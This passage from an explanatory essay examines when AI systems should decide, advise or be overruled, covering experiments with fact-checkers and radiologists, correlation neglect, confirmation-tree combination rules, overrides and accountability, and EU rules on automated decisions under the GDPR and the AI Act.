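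| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and slightly worse when it was confident. The crossover points were about 33% and 69%, so the best policy lets the AI decide every case outside that range. The estimates also gave a predicted accuracy for each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% |
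| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

In September 2024, a second experiment with new participants tested all of these policies except full automation, plus one that gave people only three levels of AI estimate. Each result was within 1.6 points of its prediction. Showing people the estimate in the uncertain cases made no detectable difference, but it raised their accuracy by about 6 points when they had to decide every case.

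The experiment also gives a reason not to assume that an input design is best. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate an ideal formula would be if it received both the AI's estimate and each person's own probability. It would have been barely more accurate than selective automation, and asking people for an input on every statement would have taken far more of their time.

People relied too little on the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

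The best division of work changes as the AI improves. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. It also concerns laypeople checking facts already on Wikipedia, so they are unlikely to know anything that a good model with web search can't find.

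### When advice makes experts worse

Radiologists often know something that the AI doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The reference answer was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

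The clinical history made the radiologists' readings more accurate. The AI's predictions didn't improve accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and the researchers found that they also treated it as independent evidence when it came partly from the same X-ray. The first mistake can't explain why the extra information did harm, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would still gain a little from the prediction.

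Suppose one in five patients has pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray makes the odds four times as high. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the radiologist puts the chance at 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 50%. That estimate adds no new information, but a radiologist who counts the shadow again multiplies the odds by another four and arrives at 80%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and works out when it matters. In its model, the benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the harm done when the person combines the two badly. The result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

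With little overlap between the person's information and the AI's, advice helps even when the AI is weak. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, so its advice should be withheld until it improves. With a lot of overlap, advice is never the best option, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. These conclusions come from a mathematical model, but they give designers a reason to measure overlap as well as the AI's accuracy. A highly accurate AI that reads the same X-ray as the doctor may be a worse adviser than a less accurate one that reads a blood test.

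People who hold private information also have difficulty knowing when to depart from an algorithm's advice. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* uses the term "naive advice weighting" for the suspected habit of giving the algorithm the same weight every time.

A shop manager forecasts ordinary weekly sales of 88 when past sales imply 100, and she always settles halfway between the algorithm's forecast and her own. In an ordinary week she settles on 94, although she has no reason to doubt the algorithm. In a week when a festival will add 20 sales, the algorithm still forecasts 100, she forecasts 108, and she settles on 104, when the right answer is 120. She departs from the algorithm too much in the first week and too little in the second, so no fixed weight on her forecast would correct both. Both forecasts would be right if she were asked only for an adjustment to the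 algorithm's forecast, because she would give 0 in the first week and 20 in the second.

People sometimes disregard advice. Liu and colleagues mention a large trial in which some caseworkers received software that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

According to Berger and colleagues' summary of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, but a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Whether advice helps therefore depends on whether the alternative is an unaided person or an unsupervised AI.

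### Conditions for using a person's answer as an input

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses "synergy" only for a combination that is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. It shows that synergy depends on whether the person and the AI correct each other's errors, not just on how accurate each is overall.

A rule that accepts any answer on which the person and the AI agree can differ from the AI only when the two disagree, so it beats the AI if it corrects more wrong answers than it overturns right ones. On the averages from the ten datasets, people with advice corrected about 10 AI errors per 100 cases but rejected about 14 right answers, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. The confirmation tree corrected about six errors and overturned about six right answers, which made it roughly as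 accurate as the AI. These figures are rough and hide large differences between tasks, but they show no clear advantage for the tree over full automation, even though it clearly beat advice.

An input design therefore needs people who know something the AI doesn't, or who at least make different mistakes. The radiologists with the clinical history met the first condition. A second language model trained on similar data, or a person who has already seen the AI's answer, may meet neither. In Campagner and colleagues' analysis of seven clinical cases, synergy was possible even when people trusted the AI somewhat too much, as long as the errors of people and AI were sufficiently unrelated. A large advantage for the AI could prevent synergy by discouraging people from correcting it.

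People also have to be able to judge the case without help, which the participants reading hotel reviews could not do. This ability can fade. Berger and colleagues cite concerns that doctors who rely on AI lose their skills, and argue that the tree protects those skills because people keep forming their own opinions. Selective automation could have the opposite effect, because it leaves people only the cases that are difficult for the AI and gives them little practice on ordinary ones.

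The designer needs enough similar cases with measurable outcomes to check which arrangement is best. Suppose the AI is really right in 62% of disagreements. The designer would need about 130 disagreements to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result showing that the AI does better than a coin toss. If the human and the AI disagree in a third of cases, that means about 400 cases with known outcomes. A hospital can collect that many skin lesion cases in months, but a government deciding whether to close its borders in a pandemic has too few similar cases to run this check.

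Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for local ones. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A rule that gave the program a vote based on its developer's figures would have given it too much influence.

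Finally, the gain in accuracy has to justify collecting the extra judgments. When a mistake would do little harm or the AI is much more accurate than people, it may be best to use no human input, except on a random sample of cases to check that the AI is still working.

### Cases that a rule handles badly

A combination rule can go wrong even when all these conditions hold, because its inputs are chosen in advance. It can miss a rare but decisive fact, such as the racehorse's broken leg, that a human decision-maker can act on immediately.

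The confirmation tree can suppress such a fact. Suppose a nurse learns from a patient's daughter that the patient has stopped taking his heart medicine, and judges that he isn't safe to go home. The AI classifies him as safe. The tiebreaker, who has only the file, will probably agree with the AI. The tree counts the nurse's answer as one vote among three, although hers is the only one based on the fact that matters. Letting her pass on her reason would solve the problem but make the two human judgments less independent. An organisation could allow this only for facts missing from the file, or let the nurse stop the discharge until someone had checked.

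Overrides need limits too, because people think they have found an exception to the rule more often than they have. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it, though about one in ten did better. A sensible compromise is to require a written reason for each override and, where outcomes are available, to compare the results with the rule's answers.

Some decisions have no agreed target. Liu and colleagues describe research on how American authorities decide who gets help with rent. The authorities' priorities mixed ideas about who deserves help, ties to the local community and medical need. An algorithm could predict which applicants would otherwise become homeless, but this would not show how much weight to give to an applicant's 30 years of living in the town. People can supply judgments about these considerations as inputs, but somebody still has to set the weights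 and defend them publicly, and calling the result a prediction would hide that choice.

Accountability is a separate reason for having a person decide. Berger and colleagues rightly say that the tree preserves human agency because at least one person always supports the final answer, but supporting an answer is different from being responsible for it. The first judge gives an opinion without knowing whether it will prevail, and the tiebreaker may never meet the patient. If the decision is wrong, each can reasonably say that the procedure made it. An organisation that uses such a rule has to make someone responsible for the rule and someone responsible for stopping it in a particular case.

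The person affected also has an interest in being heard. As Liu and colleagues point out, people subject to these systems can only respond, appeal or contest. A tenant facing eviction may have a receipt that isn't in the landlord's records. A hearing is meaningful only if the listener can change the result, and a judge who can only enter a score from one to five doesn't have that power. This argument allows a rule to make the first decision if anyone who objects can get a real review, although people who are ill, busy or unfamiliar with the system are less likely to ask for one.

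### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

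Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely approves whatever the computer recommends. The guidelines require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. A score can therefore count as the decision if it has enough influence in practice, even if the lender calls it advice.

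The EU AI Act instead requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. A legal power to disregard advice also can't ensure that people use that power well, as the experiments on advice show.

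These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The GDPR's rules apply in the meantime.

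The AI Act comes close to prescribing a combination rule in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from a biometric feature such as their face. The organisation generally may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. An ordinary confirmation tree would not comply, because it lets one person and the AI settle a case.

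It is less clear how the GDPR treats a tree that decides on loans. A person judges every application, so the decision is arguably not based solely on automated processing. But nobody reviews the result when the first judge and the AI agree, and the first judge can't change it when they disagree. A lender could reduce the legal risk by naming an employee who can reopen any application, hear the applicant and overrule the tree.
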